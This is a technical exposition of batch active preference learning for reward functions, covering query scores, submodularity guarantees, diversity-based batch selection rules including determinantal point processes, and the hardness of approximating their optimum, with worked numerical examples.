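# Choosing preference queries in batches: what the guarantees say and what weakens them

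## Preference queries, the one-at-a-time guarantee and the reason for batches

Active preference learning finds out what a person wants by repeatedly asking which of two options they prefer. A program tries to choose the pairs whose answers will be most informative. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied the method to driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They used comparisons because people often cannot demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine and find it hard to say how many points a manoeuvre deserves, so it is easier to show them two manoeuvres and ask them to pick one.

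The same sort of question is common in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and train the language model against it. In either field, such a question is called a preference query. Under idealised assumptions, there is a proven guarantee for a learner (the program that picks the queries) that waits for each answer before picking the next query. But labelling projects often have many people working at the same time, and then the learner must choose many queries before any answer comes back.

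### Rewards, answers and beliefs

Write ξ for an option, which may be a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through) or a piece of text. A list of d numbers, φ(ξ), describes its features. For a drive these might be average speed, distance to the nearest car and time spent out of lane. The standard model takes the person's reward to be a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

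The weights w are what the learner does not know. A query sets ξ_A against ξ_B, and under this model only the difference between their features matters:

ψ = φ(ξ_A) − φ(ξ_B)

If w·ψ is positive, ξ_A has the higher reward. Two queries with the same ψ are equivalent in the model, however different they look on a screen.

People do not answer perfectly, so the model makes the answer a matter of probability. Let I = +1 if the person picks ξ_A and −1 if they pick ξ_B. Then

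P(I | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−I w·ψ))

When the two rewards are equal, each option has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 raises the better option's chance to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. So under this model, mistakes are most likely when the rewards are close.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the same formula for language models. Statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. Here φ comes from the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response, which is 4,096 numbers long for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, and estimating w amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. They point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding ten points to every response's reward would not change any answer. Results from robots may not carry over directly, because developers usually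 train the whole reward model end to end, so φ shifts during training, while the theory mostly treats it as fixed.

The learner keeps a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over the possible weights. After an answer it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | I) ∝ P(I | w) p(w)

Weights that made the answer likely gain probability, and the others lose it. With several answers, the learner multiplies in one factor for each, which assumes that the answers are independent once w is known. An annotator who gets ten answers wrong because they misunderstood the instructions violates this assumption.

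In practice the belief has no convenient formula, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) represents it by 1,000 sampled values of w. These are restricted to vectors of length at most 1 because w and 2w rank all options identically. To speed up the sampling, the paper also replaces the logistic formula with min(1, exp(I w·ψ)), which is simpler and has roughly the same shape.

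### Two scores for a query

Before anyone answers a query, the learner needs a score for how useful it would be. Two such scores recur in the literature.

Volume removal is the older one for preference queries. "Volume" here means probability mass. If the person gives answer I, each candidate w keeps a share P(I | w) of its mass, and the rest goes. The score takes whichever answer would remove less:

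volume removal = min { E_w[1 − P(+1 | w)], E_w[1 − P(−1 | w)] }

The expectations are taken over the current belief. Let p̄ be the average of P(+1 | w), which is the learner's forecast probability that the person will choose ξ_A. The score is the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄, so it is highest, at one half, for queries where the learner considers both answers equally likely. Some papers average over the two answers instead of taking the worse one, which gives 2p̄(1 − p̄) and ranks two-option queries in the same order.

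Information gain is the mutual information between the answer and w. One can write it as the expected drop in the entropy H of the belief, or, equivalently, in terms of the answer:

information gain = H(w) − E_I[H(w | I)] = H(I) − E_w[H(I | w)]

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, favour the second form because its terms are easy to interpret. H(I) is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain even if w were known, because the person is unsure too. Once the 1,000 samples have been drawn, the score takes about as much computation as volume removal.

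Volume removal can give the same score to an informative query and a nearly uninformative one. Suppose half of the belief gives ξ_A a 90% chance and the other half gives it 10%. The overall forecast is even, so volume removal is one half, and information gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If the two halves instead give 60% and 40%, volume removal is still one half, but information gain falls to 0.03 bits. This defect has consequences for the proofs that rely on volume removal.

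If answers contain no noise, the subtracted term vanishes and the scores agree on which query is best: the one that cuts the belief in half. *Active Learning* (Hino, 2020) gives the textbook example of finding a single unknown threshold between 0 and 1. Locating it to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels at random points, but only on the order of log(1/ε) if each question is asked at the midpoint of the remaining interval. For an accuracy of one in a thousand, that means about ten questions instead of roughly a thousand. This saving is the main reason people use active learning.

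### Diminishing returns

Both scores take into account only the next answer. A learner could plan its whole course of questions, including what it would ask after every possible answer, but finding the best plan is NP-hard. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) adds that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can even guarantee an expected number of questions within a factor of the minimum that grows more slowly than log n, where n is the number of hypotheses. Practical learners are therefore greedy, and choose the query with the best score now. Greedy selection does poorly on many problems, but it works reasonably well here because of diminishing returns.

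For sets, the name of this property is submodularity. Let f(A) be the value of a set A. The function f is submodular if, whenever A is contained in B and e is in neither,

f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

For example, f might count the rooms watched by sensors along a corridor. A new sensor that sees rooms 3, 4 and 5 adds three rooms if the existing sensors cover rooms 1 and 2, but only one if they cover rooms 1 to 4. Nemhauser and others proved in 1978 that when f is submodular, is zero for the empty set and never falls as items are added, picking k items greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the value of the best set of k.

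That theorem concerns sets, and a learner that reacts to answers does not have a set. It has a strategy, a rule for what to ask next given everything observed so far. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the idea. Write Δ(e | o) for the expected gain from query e once the learner has made observations o. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(e | o) ≥ Δ(e | o′)

whenever o′ contains all of o and possibly more. Their running example is again sensors, except that each may turn out to be broken, and one finds out only after installing it.

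Noise-free preference queries are a neater example of adaptive submodularity. Suppose the remaining candidates that predict the person will pick ξ_A have total mass a, and those that predict ξ_B have total mass b. The person picks ξ_A with probability a/(a+b), which removes mass b, and otherwise picks ξ_B, which removes mass a. The expected removal is therefore 2ab/(a+b). If there are eight equally likely candidates and the query splits them four against four, it removes half of the total mass. If an earlier answer has already left only four, and the query splits them two against two, it removes a quarter of the original mass. Earlier answers never increase a or b, and the expected removal never increases when a or b shrinks, so the mass removed is adaptive submodular.

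Adaptive submodularity can fail, as in the "treasure hunting" problems Golovin and Krause describe, where the answers to a group of questions together reveal where something valuable lies but are nearly useless separately. Without adaptive submodularity, there are instances that no efficient method can solve even approximately well, under standard assumptions about computation. The property depends on the probability distribution as well as on f, so the same objective can have it under one prior belief but not another.

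### The guarantee for asking one at a time

Golovin and Krause's theorem covers any objective that is adaptive submodular and adaptive monotone, the latter meaning that another query never lowers the expected value. Let a greedy sequential strategy ask ℓ queries, and compare it with the best possible sequential strategy that asks k. Then

value of greedy with ℓ queries ≥ (1 − e^(−ℓ/k)) × value of the best with k queries

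With ℓ = k the factor is 1 − 1/e, the same 63% as for sets. Twice as many queries raise it to 86%, and three times as many to 95%. The greedy learner needs ln(1/ε) times as many queries as its rival to reach a factor of 1 − ε.

The proof compares greedy selection with the best k-query strategy. Suppose greedy has reached expected value F, and the best strategy would reach F*. If the learner now ran the best strategy from its beginning, keeping the answers it already has, the total would be at least F* by monotonicity. The k added queries would therefore contribute at least F* − F, an average of at least (F* − F)/k each. By adaptive submodularity, each of them would be worth at least as much if asked immediately. So some query available now is worth at least (F* − F)/k, and greedy picks the most valuable one. Each greedy query therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, and after ℓ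 queries at most (1 − 1/k)^ℓ ≤ e^(−ℓ/k) of the original gap is left.

A weaker form of the guarantee holds if each query the learner chooses is worth at least 1/α of the best one available. The exponent then becomes −ℓ/(αk). This matters for robots because the search over pairs of trajectories is seldom exact. Golovin and Krause observe that this also gives some protection against a wrong prior, as long as the error distorts the estimated gains by no more than a constant factor.

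How useful the 63% guarantee is depends on what f measures. When f is the mass removed, it cannot exceed 1. Twenty perfect halvings leave about a millionth of the belief, but a strategy that leaves 37% still satisfies the guarantee, and two good questions would achieve that. To guarantee that only about a millionth remains, the theorem requires roughly fourteen times as many queries as the rival strategy used. A bound on the number of queries needed to single out the true hypothesis is more useful here. For noise-free answers, Golovin and colleagues bound greedy halving at ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimal expected number of queries, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With a thousand equally likely candidates, the factor is just under eight.

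Noise weakens these guarantees. Golovin and colleagues handle mistaken answers by replacing each hypothesis with a family of copies, one for every pattern of mistakes, so that each copy determines every answer. The learner only needs to find the right family, but greedy halving can waste questions on telling copies within a family apart. In their worst instance, with n hypotheses, halving asks n/2 questions on average when one would be enough. Their alternative, EC², greedily chooses questions to eliminate pairs of copies from different families with as much total weight as possible. This objective is adaptive submodular, and the expected number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimum, even when errors are correlated in a known way. However, p_min is now the probability of the rarest copy, so the bound loosens as the number of possible error patterns grows. *Near-optimal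 Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) extends this approach and tests its method on pairwise preferences.

Information gain has a weaker claim to the sequential guarantee than expected mass removed does. Bıyık and colleagues state a bound of the form 1 − ε for information gain, arguing that mutual information is submodular and monotone. But their argument concerns sets, and a proof about sets does not establish a guarantee for a learner that adapts to each answer. *Near-optimal Adaptive Pool-based Active Learning with General Loss*, by Nguyen, Lee and Ye, shows the difference using label entropy, which equals information gain when answers are noise-free. If all the questions are chosen before any label arrives, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value. If the learner sees each label before choosing the next question, no constant fraction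 is guaranteed in general. In the paper's counterexample, some questions are distractors, with very uncertain answers that give no information about anything else. Another question is slightly less uncertain, but its answer would make many informative questions available. The greedy learner asks only the distractors. Expected mass removed keeps the 1 − 1/e guarantee in the paper's noise-free setting. Information gain may still perform well on ordinary preference problems, where such traps may be rare.

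### Why ask in batches

A batch is a set of b queries that the learner chooses before it sees any of their answers. A round is one cycle of choosing a batch, collecting the answers and updating the belief. With b = 10, 100 queries take 10 rounds, whereas a sequential learner needs 100 rounds.

The most immediate benefit of batches is less waiting. Between questions, a sequential learner must draw new samples from its belief and search for the best new pair while the person waits. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) report in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that participants in an earlier user study complained about this delay.

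Refitting the reward model also takes time, especially for larger models. If the model is a Gaussian process (a flexible statistical model that is slow to fit) or a neural network, updating it after every answer may take longer than the answering does. Hino adds that one extra label may not meaningfully change a deep network, so much of that effort is wasted.

Batches also let annotators label in parallel, which they cannot do when each question depends on the previous answer. This is useful only if it makes sense to pool their answers. Biyik and colleagues limit the claim to people with the same or similar preferences. When the goal is to learn one particular user's weights, other annotators' answers do not help.

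In exchange, the learner chooses the tenth query in a batch without knowing the first nine answers, so it will usually need more queries in total. Choosing a batch is also computationally harder than choosing a single query. In their simulations, Bıyık and Sadigh draw batches of ten from 500,000 candidate pairs. There are about 3 × 10^50 such batches, each with 1,024 possible patterns of answers. Searching them all is infeasible, so every practical method is an approximation, and we would like to know how good it is.

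### What a guarantee compares

With n queries in total, the batch size b determines which answers a query can depend on. In the sequential setting, b is 1 and every query can depend on all earlier answers. In the batched setting, b is between 1 and n, and a query can depend on answers from earlier rounds but not from its own. When all queries are fixed in advance, b equals n and no query depends on any answer. In the single-threshold problem, ten noise-free questions narrow the interval to 1/1,024 of its length if asked in sequence, 1/36 if asked in two batches of five, and 1/11 if all are fixed at the start.

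A sequential learner can always copy a batched one by ignoring answers until the round is over, and a batched learner can copy a fixed plan in the same way. So the best sequential strategy is at least as good as the best batched one, which is at least as good as the best fixed plan. This ordering matters because theorems about batches all guarantee performance close to some optimum, and they differ mainly in which optimum they use for comparison.

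Some guarantees compare the chosen batch with the best possible batch of the same size, given the current belief. Such a guarantee covers a single round. It measures how well the algorithm solved the selection problem, and it holds whether or not batching is a good idea.

Other guarantees compare a whole run with the best strategy that also works in batches of size b. That strategy can use the answers from each round to plan the next, and it can accept a mediocre batch now to get a better one later. A learner that picks the best possible batch in every round could therefore still do worse than that strategy.

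The most demanding comparison is with the best sequential strategy, which sees every answer before choosing the next query. Anyone deciding whether to batch needs this comparison because it includes what is lost by not waiting for answers. Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence theorem compares batch selection with a strategy of this sort, and the number of queries the theorem allows the batched learner grows in proportion to the batch size b.

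## Diversity methods: clustering, elimination and determinantal point processes

The simplest way to fill a batch of ten is to score every candidate query and take the ten highest. But queries with nearly the same ψ have nearly the same score, so all ten may be versions of one question. The earlier query, on which the two halves of the belief forecast 90% and 10%, yields 0.53 bits. Asking it twice in one batch yields only 0.74 bits in total, whereas two equally good questions about unrelated parts of w would yield 1.06. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab also notes that asking two such similar queries is wasteful, even though each can be very informative on its own.

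Bıyık and Sadigh proposed several rules that spread a batch out in feature space, and Bıyık and colleagues later added a method based on a determinantal point process. All of these methods use the scores of individual queries and the distances between their ψ vectors, and none calculates what the answers would jointly reveal about w.

### Making a shortlist

A sequential learner can search the continuous space of trajectories for its next query. This works badly for a batch, because small changes to a trajectory hardly change the score, and repeated searches can return almost the same query. The batch methods therefore start with a fixed pool of K randomly sampled pairs of trajectories and compute ψ for each pair. The experiments used K = 500,000.

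In each round the program uses its 1,000 samples of w to score every pair in the pool and keeps the N highest-scoring pairs. N is 20 times the batch size, or 200 for a batch of ten. One of the rules below then picks b queries from this shortlist. The score was volume removal in the 2018 paper and information gain in the 2024 one, but the rules work with either.

Scoring the pool takes about 500 million evaluations of the answer model per round, which a computer can manage. Exhaustive search is infeasible even with the shortlist, because there are about 2 × 10^16 ways to choose ten queries from the 200 shortlisted.

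The shortlist keeps the later steps from filling the batch with unusual but useless queries. However, it is also selected by top score, only with a larger quota, and 200 out of 500,000 is just 0.04% of the pool. If those 200 queries are all in one region, no later rule can recover a good query from elsewhere. A larger N leaves more room for diversity but admits weaker queries.

### Four rules for choosing from the shortlist

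Suppose b = 2 and the shortlist contains six queries whose ψ vectors lie on a straight line. The table gives each query's position on the line and its score.

| Position | 0 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

**Top-score selection** picks the queries at 0.10 and 0.22, which are close neighbours. Both papers call this "greedy selection", but that name also fits better methods. The rule would be right if the answers were independent under the current belief, because the information from a batch would then be the sum of the individual scores. Bıyık and Sadigh state that this independence assumption is false.

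**Medoid selection** sorts the shortlist into b clusters and takes the medoid of each, which is the member with the smallest average distance to the others. The papers use k-medoids for this instead of the more common k-means, which represents each cluster by the average of its members. An average of ψ vectors may not correspond to any pair of trajectories that the robot could carry out, and even if it does, its score may be low. In the example, the clusters are the three queries on the left and the three on the right, and the medoids are at 0.10 and 1.20. The rule ignores scores once the shortlist exists, so it selects the query at 1.20, which has the lowest score of all six.

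**Boundary medoid selection** tries to spread the chosen queries further apart. It discards the points inside the convex hull of the shortlist (the smallest convex shape that contains all the points) and clusters only those on the boundary. On a line, the boundary is the two end points, so the rule takes 0 and 1.35. Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021), whose software library *APReL* includes all of these methods, note that the rule works only if queries can be mapped to points in Euclidean space, and that the hull cannot always be found efficiently. The rule also has less effect in high dimensions. Any 200 points in general position in a space of 199 or more dimensions are all corners of their hull, so with the 4,096 features of a language model the rule would discard nothing and reduce to ordinary medoid selection.

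**Successive elimination** finds the two closest queries on the shortlist, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until b are left. In the example, 0 and 0.10 are closest, so it drops 0. It then compares 0.10 with 0.22 and drops 0.22, compares 1.20 with 1.35 and drops 1.20, and compares 1.00 with 1.35 and drops 1.00. The batch is 0.10 and 1.35, the highest-scoring query from each side.

Successive elimination removes a query only when a neighbour has a higher score, so it always keeps the highest-scoring query. Bıyık and Sadigh's convergence theorem relies on this property, which top-score selection also has but the two clustering rules don't. However, successive elimination ignores how far apart the two scores are. It also keeps any shortlisted query that has no near neighbours, however low its score.

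Bıyık and Sadigh present successive elimination as a way to approximate max-sum diversification, the problem of choosing b points with the largest total distance between them. That problem is NP-hard, and it is also a doubtful goal for a batch because its best solution can consist of duplicates. For example, four points spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have a total distance of 3.33, while two points at each end have a total of 4. Successive elimination removes duplicates first, and is closer to a rule for keeping the smallest distance between points large. This probably makes it a better method than solving the max-sum problem exactly.

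### A determinant as the score of a whole batch

The rules so far treat score and distance in separate steps. A determinantal point process (DPP) combines them in one number for each possible batch. It is a probability distribution over subsets, defined by a symmetric matrix L with one row and one column per candidate:

P(A) ∝ det L_A

Here L_A is the submatrix of L containing only the rows and columns of the queries in A. L must be positive semidefinite so that no subset gets a negative probability. Batch selection considers only subsets of size b. If A consists of queries i and j, the determinant is L_ii L_jj − L_ij², so the pair is less probable when the two queries are similar, meaning that L_ij is large.

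Biyik and colleagues build L from a similarity matrix S and the individual scores q:

S_ij = exp(−‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖² / 2σ²)

L_ij = q_i^(γ/α) S_ij q_j^(γ/α)

The similarity is 1 for two queries with the same ψ and falls towards 0 as their ψ values move apart. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains the determinant geometrically. Each query is an arrow whose length depends on its score, and similar queries point in similar directions. The determinant is the squared volume of the box that the chosen arrows span. ("Volume" here means geometric volume and is unrelated to volume removal.) Long arrows at wide angles span a large box. Two arrows that point the same way span no area, so a batch containing an exact duplicate has probability zero.

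For a numerical example, set γ/α = 1 and take three queries with scores 1, 0.95 and 0.7. Let the similarity be 0.9 between queries 1 and 2 and 0.1 between queries 1 and 3. Then

det L_{1,2} = 1² × 0.95² × (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.17

det L_{1,3} = 1² × 0.7² × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.49

Top-score selection takes {1, 2}. The most probable pair under the DPP is {1, 3}, because {2, 3} cannot exceed 0.44 whatever its similarity. The DPP would still favor {1, 3} over {1, 2} if query 3's score were 0.5, but not if it were 0.4. Successive elimination, by contrast, would drop query 2 and keep query 3 even if query 3's score were 0.05.

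### What σ, γ and α do

The parameter σ sets the distance at which two queries begin to count as similar. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of about 0.46σ, and a similarity of 0.1 to about 2.1σ. If σ is tiny, distinct queries have almost no similarity, so S is close to the identity matrix and the DPP favours the same batch as top-score selection. If σ is very large, all queries are nearly identical under this measure, and differences in distance weigh more heavily.

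As a rule of thumb, Biyik and colleagues set σ to the expected distance between the closest two of b points scattered uniformly at random in a unit cube with one dimension per feature. So σ shrinks as batches grow and rises with the number of features, but it does not depend on which queries are on the shortlist.

The roles of the other two parameters are easier to see when the scores are taken out of the determinant. The general version of the method raises the determinant to the power α, which gives

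P(A) ∝ (product of the scores in A)^(2γ) × (det S_A)^α

Thus γ weights informativeness and α weights diversity. When γ = 0, the scores have no effect, and as α approaches 0, only the scores matter. In the three-query example, the most probable pair changes from {1, 3} to {1, 2} once γ/α exceeds about 2.7.

If the program samples its batch at random from the DPP, the absolute sizes of γ and α matter too. With both equal to 1, {1, 3} is 2.8 times as likely as the redundant pair {1, 2}, which would still come up fairly often. Doubling both parameters squares the ratio, to 8. Biyik and colleagues instead look for the mode, the single most probable batch, which is also faster to approximate than a random sample. They remark that α then becomes irrelevant, because raising every determinant to the same power does not change which is largest. This is true of α as an outer exponent, but the ratio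 γ/α is still inside L and has to be chosen. They set γ to 1.

### Searching for the most probable batch

The program finds the mode approximately by greedy search. It begins with the highest-scoring query and at each step adds the query that makes the determinant largest. Geometrically, a new query contributes the part of its arrow perpendicular to the space spanned by the arrows already chosen. A query that resembles a combination of several chosen queries therefore contributes little, even if it is not very close to any one of them. Successive elimination compares queries only in pairs, so it would not detect this redundancy.

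Greedy search can go wrong because it never takes back a choice. Suppose three queries lie in a row, with a score of 1 for the middle one and 0.95 for each of the others, and a similarity of 0.6 between neighbours. The two outer queries are twice as far apart as neighbours are, so their similarity is 0.13. Greedy search takes the middle query and then one of its neighbours, which gives a determinant of 0.58, while the two outer queries would have given 0.80.

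Some loss is unavoidable for any fast method in the worst case, because finding the mode exactly is NP-hard. Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, give a proof that starts from a problem known to be hard. Given 3M objects and a collection of triples, the problem is to decide whether some M of the triples cover every object exactly once. Each triple becomes a column with 1/√3 in the rows of its three objects and 0 elsewhere. Every column then has length 1, and triples that share no object give perpendicular columns. If an exact cover exists, its M columns therefore span a box of volume 1. Otherwise, any M columns include an overlapping pair, and the volume is at most 2√2/3, about 0.94. An efficient algorithm that always came within 5% of the largest volume would therefore solve this problem, and with it every problem in NP.

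The gap also grows with the size of the batch. Civril and Magdon-Ismail (2010), in *Exponential Inapproximability of Selecting a Maximum Volume Sub-matrix*, proved that, for some constant c above 0, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of 2^(cb) of the best unless P = NP. Their theorem covers subsets that make up a certain fixed fraction of the candidates. Ipsen and Saibaba write that one estimate in this proof "is not clear", but Di Summa and colleagues separately proved that the determinant problem is exponentially hard to approximate when the subset is as large as the dimension of the space. Nikolov (2014), in *Randomized Rounding for the Largest Simplex Problem*, describes their proof and shows how to extend the result to smaller subsets.

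These theorems concern the worst possible matrices. The matrices in Ipsen and Saibaba's proof contain many exactly perpendicular columns, which the similarity formula above never produces because S_ij is always greater than zero. Real shortlists may be much easier, but the theorems still rule out a general method with a factor close to 1 for large batches.

### How good the approximations are

Civril and Magdon-Ismail showed in earlier work that greedy search finds a volume at least 1/b! of the best possible. The determinant is the square of the volume, so it is guaranteed to be within a factor of (b!)² of the best, which Biyik and colleagues summarise as b^O(b). For ten queries, this factor is about 10^13. Nobody has shown that greedy search can do that badly. In the worst instance Civril and Magdon-Ismail constructed, it loses a factor of about 2^(b−1) in volume, and they conjecture that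 nothing worse can happen. For ten queries, that is a factor of about 512 in volume and 260,000 in the determinant.

Nikolov proved a much better factor, roughly e^b on the determinant, for a different algorithm. It relaxes the problem so that a batch may contain fractional amounts of each query, solves that easier problem, and then converts the fractions into whole choices. Bıyık and colleagues kept the relaxation but replaced the conversion with a cheaper procedure that they call maximum coordinate rounding. Give query i an amount v_i ≥ 0, with the amounts adding up to b, and define

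g(v) = Σ_A det(L_A) × (product of v_i over the queries i in A)

where the sum runs over all batches of size b. If v puts an amount of 1 on each query in one batch and 0 on the rest, g is just that batch's determinant. The largest value of g over fractional amounts is therefore at least the determinant of the best batch. The logarithm of g is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The algorithm finds the best amounts, puts the query with the largest amount into the batch, and starts again on the remaining b − 1 places, with the DPP adjusted for the query already chosen.

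The proof shows that each choice reduces g by at most a factor of e. When m places are left, filling one preserves at least ((m−1)/m)^(m−1) of the current value of g. This fraction is always more than 1/e, so b choices reduce g by at most a factor of e^b. Multiplying the exact fractions, instead of rounding each down to 1/e, gives a somewhat better factor, b^b/b!.

At b = 10, e^b is about 22,000, and the sharper form is about 2,800. The e^b guarantee therefore allows a determinant about 22,000 times smaller than the best possible. Each added query multiplies the determinant, so the logarithm is a fairer scale. On that scale the permitted loss is 10 units, or one unit per query, which is still a lot. In the three-query example, the logarithms for the good pair {1, 3} and the redundant pair {1, 2} differ by almost exactly one unit. The e^b guarantee permits a loss of two units for b = 2, so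 the redundant pair would satisfy it. The sharper factor, which is 2 for a pair, would narrowly exclude that pair. Any finite factor excludes exact duplicates, as long as some batch has a determinant above zero.

It is safer to call e^b the best known ratio, although Bıyık and colleagues say it matches the best possible one. Nikolov conjectured that no efficient algorithm can do essentially better, but left this as an open problem, and the proven hardness results show only that the loss must be exponential.

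Biyik and colleagues also compared greedy search with maximum coordinate rounding on random points in a unit square, with all scores equal. In 100 runs at each batch size, rounding found a determinant at least as large as greedy search's in 93% of cases with three queries and 97% with twenty. But they used greedy search to choose preference queries, because rounding takes much longer for large batches. The DPP that did best in most of their simulations therefore has only the weaker b^O(b) guarantee.

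All of these theorems concern the determinant of the chosen set. They do not involve the weights w or directly limit how many queries the learner will need. In the three-query example, doubling σ raises the ratio of the determinant of {1, 3} to that of {1, 2} from 2.8 to 7.2, although the queries, their answers and what those answers would reveal about w are unchanged. A batch that is far from the best determinant may teach the learner almost as much as the best one, and the batch with the best determinant may be a poor choice if S measures the wrong thing.

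### Distance is only a proxy for redundancy

Biyik and colleagues assume that queries with close ψ vectors provide similar information. This is reasonable, since in the standard model a query affects the answer only through ψ. The methods also rely on the converse, that queries with distant ψ vectors provide different information, and this can be badly wrong.

Swapping the two options in a query turns ψ into −ψ. The question and the information it provides stay the same, but if ψ has length 1, the two vectors are 2 apart. With σ = 0.5, their similarity would be 0.0003. The order of the options in a randomly sampled pair is arbitrary, so near-mirror images should be about as common in the pool as near-copies, and every distance-based rule above will count them as diverse. Boundary medoid selection may even be more likely to select them, because they tend to be on opposite sides of the hull.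 A simple fix for successive elimination and medoid selection is to use the smaller of ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖ and ‖ψ_i + ψ_j‖ as the distance, and the *APReL* library lets users supply their own distance measure. The same fix may not work for the DPP, which requires a positive semidefinite matrix, because not every distance produces one.

Length causes a similar problem. The vectors ψ and 3ψ may be far apart, but their queries test the same weighted combination of features and would always get the same answer without noise. Noisy answers are more reliable for the longer vector, which is a reason to prefer its query rather than ask both.

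Distances also depend on units. Expressing speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second multiplies that feature by 3.6. Dividing its weight in w by 3.6 leaves every answer unchanged, but queries that differ in speed are now farther apart, so the rules may choose a different batch. *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives* (2026), which applies almost the same DPP method to materials data, standardises the features and puts them on a common range before computing similarities. This removes the dependence on units, but it amounts to assuming that all features deserve equal weight.

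The deeper difficulty is that redundancy depends on what the learner already believes, but the similarities S depend only on ψ and σ. They stay the same as the belief changes, and only the scores q are updated after each round. If only two candidates for w remain and answers are free of noise, one question that separates them identifies w, and nine others are redundant however far apart they are. Close queries can also be worth asking together. Suppose the learner is looking for a threshold between 0 and 1, and earlier answers have narrowed the interval to a width of 0.01. Questions at one third and two thirds of that interval are both useful, but they are only about 0.003 apart, and with σ = 0.1 their similarity is above 0.999.

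## Guarantees against the best possible batch: joint information and submodularity

Distance is a poor measure of redundancy because it leaves out the belief. The joint information gain of a batch takes the belief into account. It is the mutual information between w and all b answers together:

G(A) = H(I_1, …, I_b) − E_w[H(I_1, …, I_b | w)]

Here A is the batch. This has the same form as the information gain of a single query, except that the b answers, taken together, replace the one answer.

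This score handles the cases where distance fails. If two candidates for w remain and there is no noise, the first question that separates them yields 1 bit and the other nine add nothing. In the narrow threshold interval, the two neighbouring questions together yield log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, compared with 0.92 for either alone. Swapping the two options in a query leaves G unchanged.

### A worked example

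Suppose w has two unknown parts, each positive or negative, with all four combinations equally likely. Each query tests the sign of one part. The person answers correctly with probability 0.9, and mistakes on different queries are independent.

A single query yields 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, like the earlier query with forecasts of 90% and 10%.

If the batch contains the same query twice, both answers are positive with probability (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, and both are negative with the same probability. Each of the two ways to disagree has probability 0.09. The joint entropy of the two answers is 1.68 bits, less than the 2 bits of two independent fair coin flips, because the first answer helps to predict the second.

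| Batch | Entropy of the answers | Entropy given w | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The same query twice | 1.68 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| One query about each part | 2.00 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

The second copy adds 0.21 bits, and a third would add 0.12. Repeating the query helps somewhat here because it averages out mistakes, but a person who repeats their first answer would add no information.

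### Why the joint gain has diminishing returns

Let e be a query outside the batch A, and write I_A for the answers to A. By the chain rule for entropy, adding e to the batch changes the joint gain by

G(A ∪ {e}) − G(A) = H(I_e | I_A) − H(I_e | w, I_A)

The right-hand side is the information that I_e adds about w once I_A is known. Mutual information is never negative, so G never falls as the batch grows. This property, called monotonicity, needs no assumption about how people make mistakes.

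Submodularity does need one. Suppose the answers are independent given w. Then someone who knows w learns nothing about I_e from the other answers, and the subtracted term becomes H(I_e | w), which is the same for every batch. Only the first term still depends on A. If a larger batch B contains A, its answers include those to A, and extra information cannot raise average uncertainty. So H(I_e | I_B) ≤ H(I_e | I_A), and therefore

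G(B ∪ {e}) − G(B) ≤ G(A ∪ {e}) − G(A)

Conditional independence is needed only to drop I_A from the subtracted term. Without it, both terms can shrink as the batch grows, and if the subtracted term shrinks faster, a query becomes more valuable in a larger batch. Shared errors can cause this. Jagalur-Mohan and Marzouk (2021), in *Batch greedy maximization of non-submodular functions*, prove the same result for choosing measurements in general and stress that it does not require Gaussian distributions.

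Since G is also zero for an empty batch, the 1978 theorem on submodular functions applies. Conditional greedy selection builds the batch one query at a time, always adding the query with the largest G(A ∪ {e}) − G(A), averaged over the answers the learner has not yet seen. The resulting batch has at least 1 − 1/e of the joint gain of the best possible batch of the same size. For small batches the factor is a little higher. It is 1 − (1 − 1/b)^b for b queries, which is 75% for two queries and 65% for ten. For submodular functions in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e.

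### Conditional greedy and top-score selection

Top-score selection, which the batch preference papers call "greedy selection", does not have this guarantee. Suppose the pool contains two copies of the query about the first part of w, and one query about the second part that people answer correctly only 85% of the time. The query about the second part provides 0.39 bits alone, less than either copy, so top-score selection takes the two copies and gets 0.74 bits. Conditional greedy selection takes one copy first. The other copy would then add only 0.21 bits, so it takes the less reliable query instead and gets 0.92 bits in total.

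When answers are independent given w, top-score selection guarantees only 1/b of the best joint gain. The best batch gains at most the sum of its queries' individual scores, which is at most b times the highest score in the pool. The top-score batch contains the query with that highest score, so it gains at least that much. The bound cannot be improved, because when answers have no noise, top-score selection could pick ten copies of a perfect question, which yield 1 bit in total, when ten unrelated ones would yield 10.

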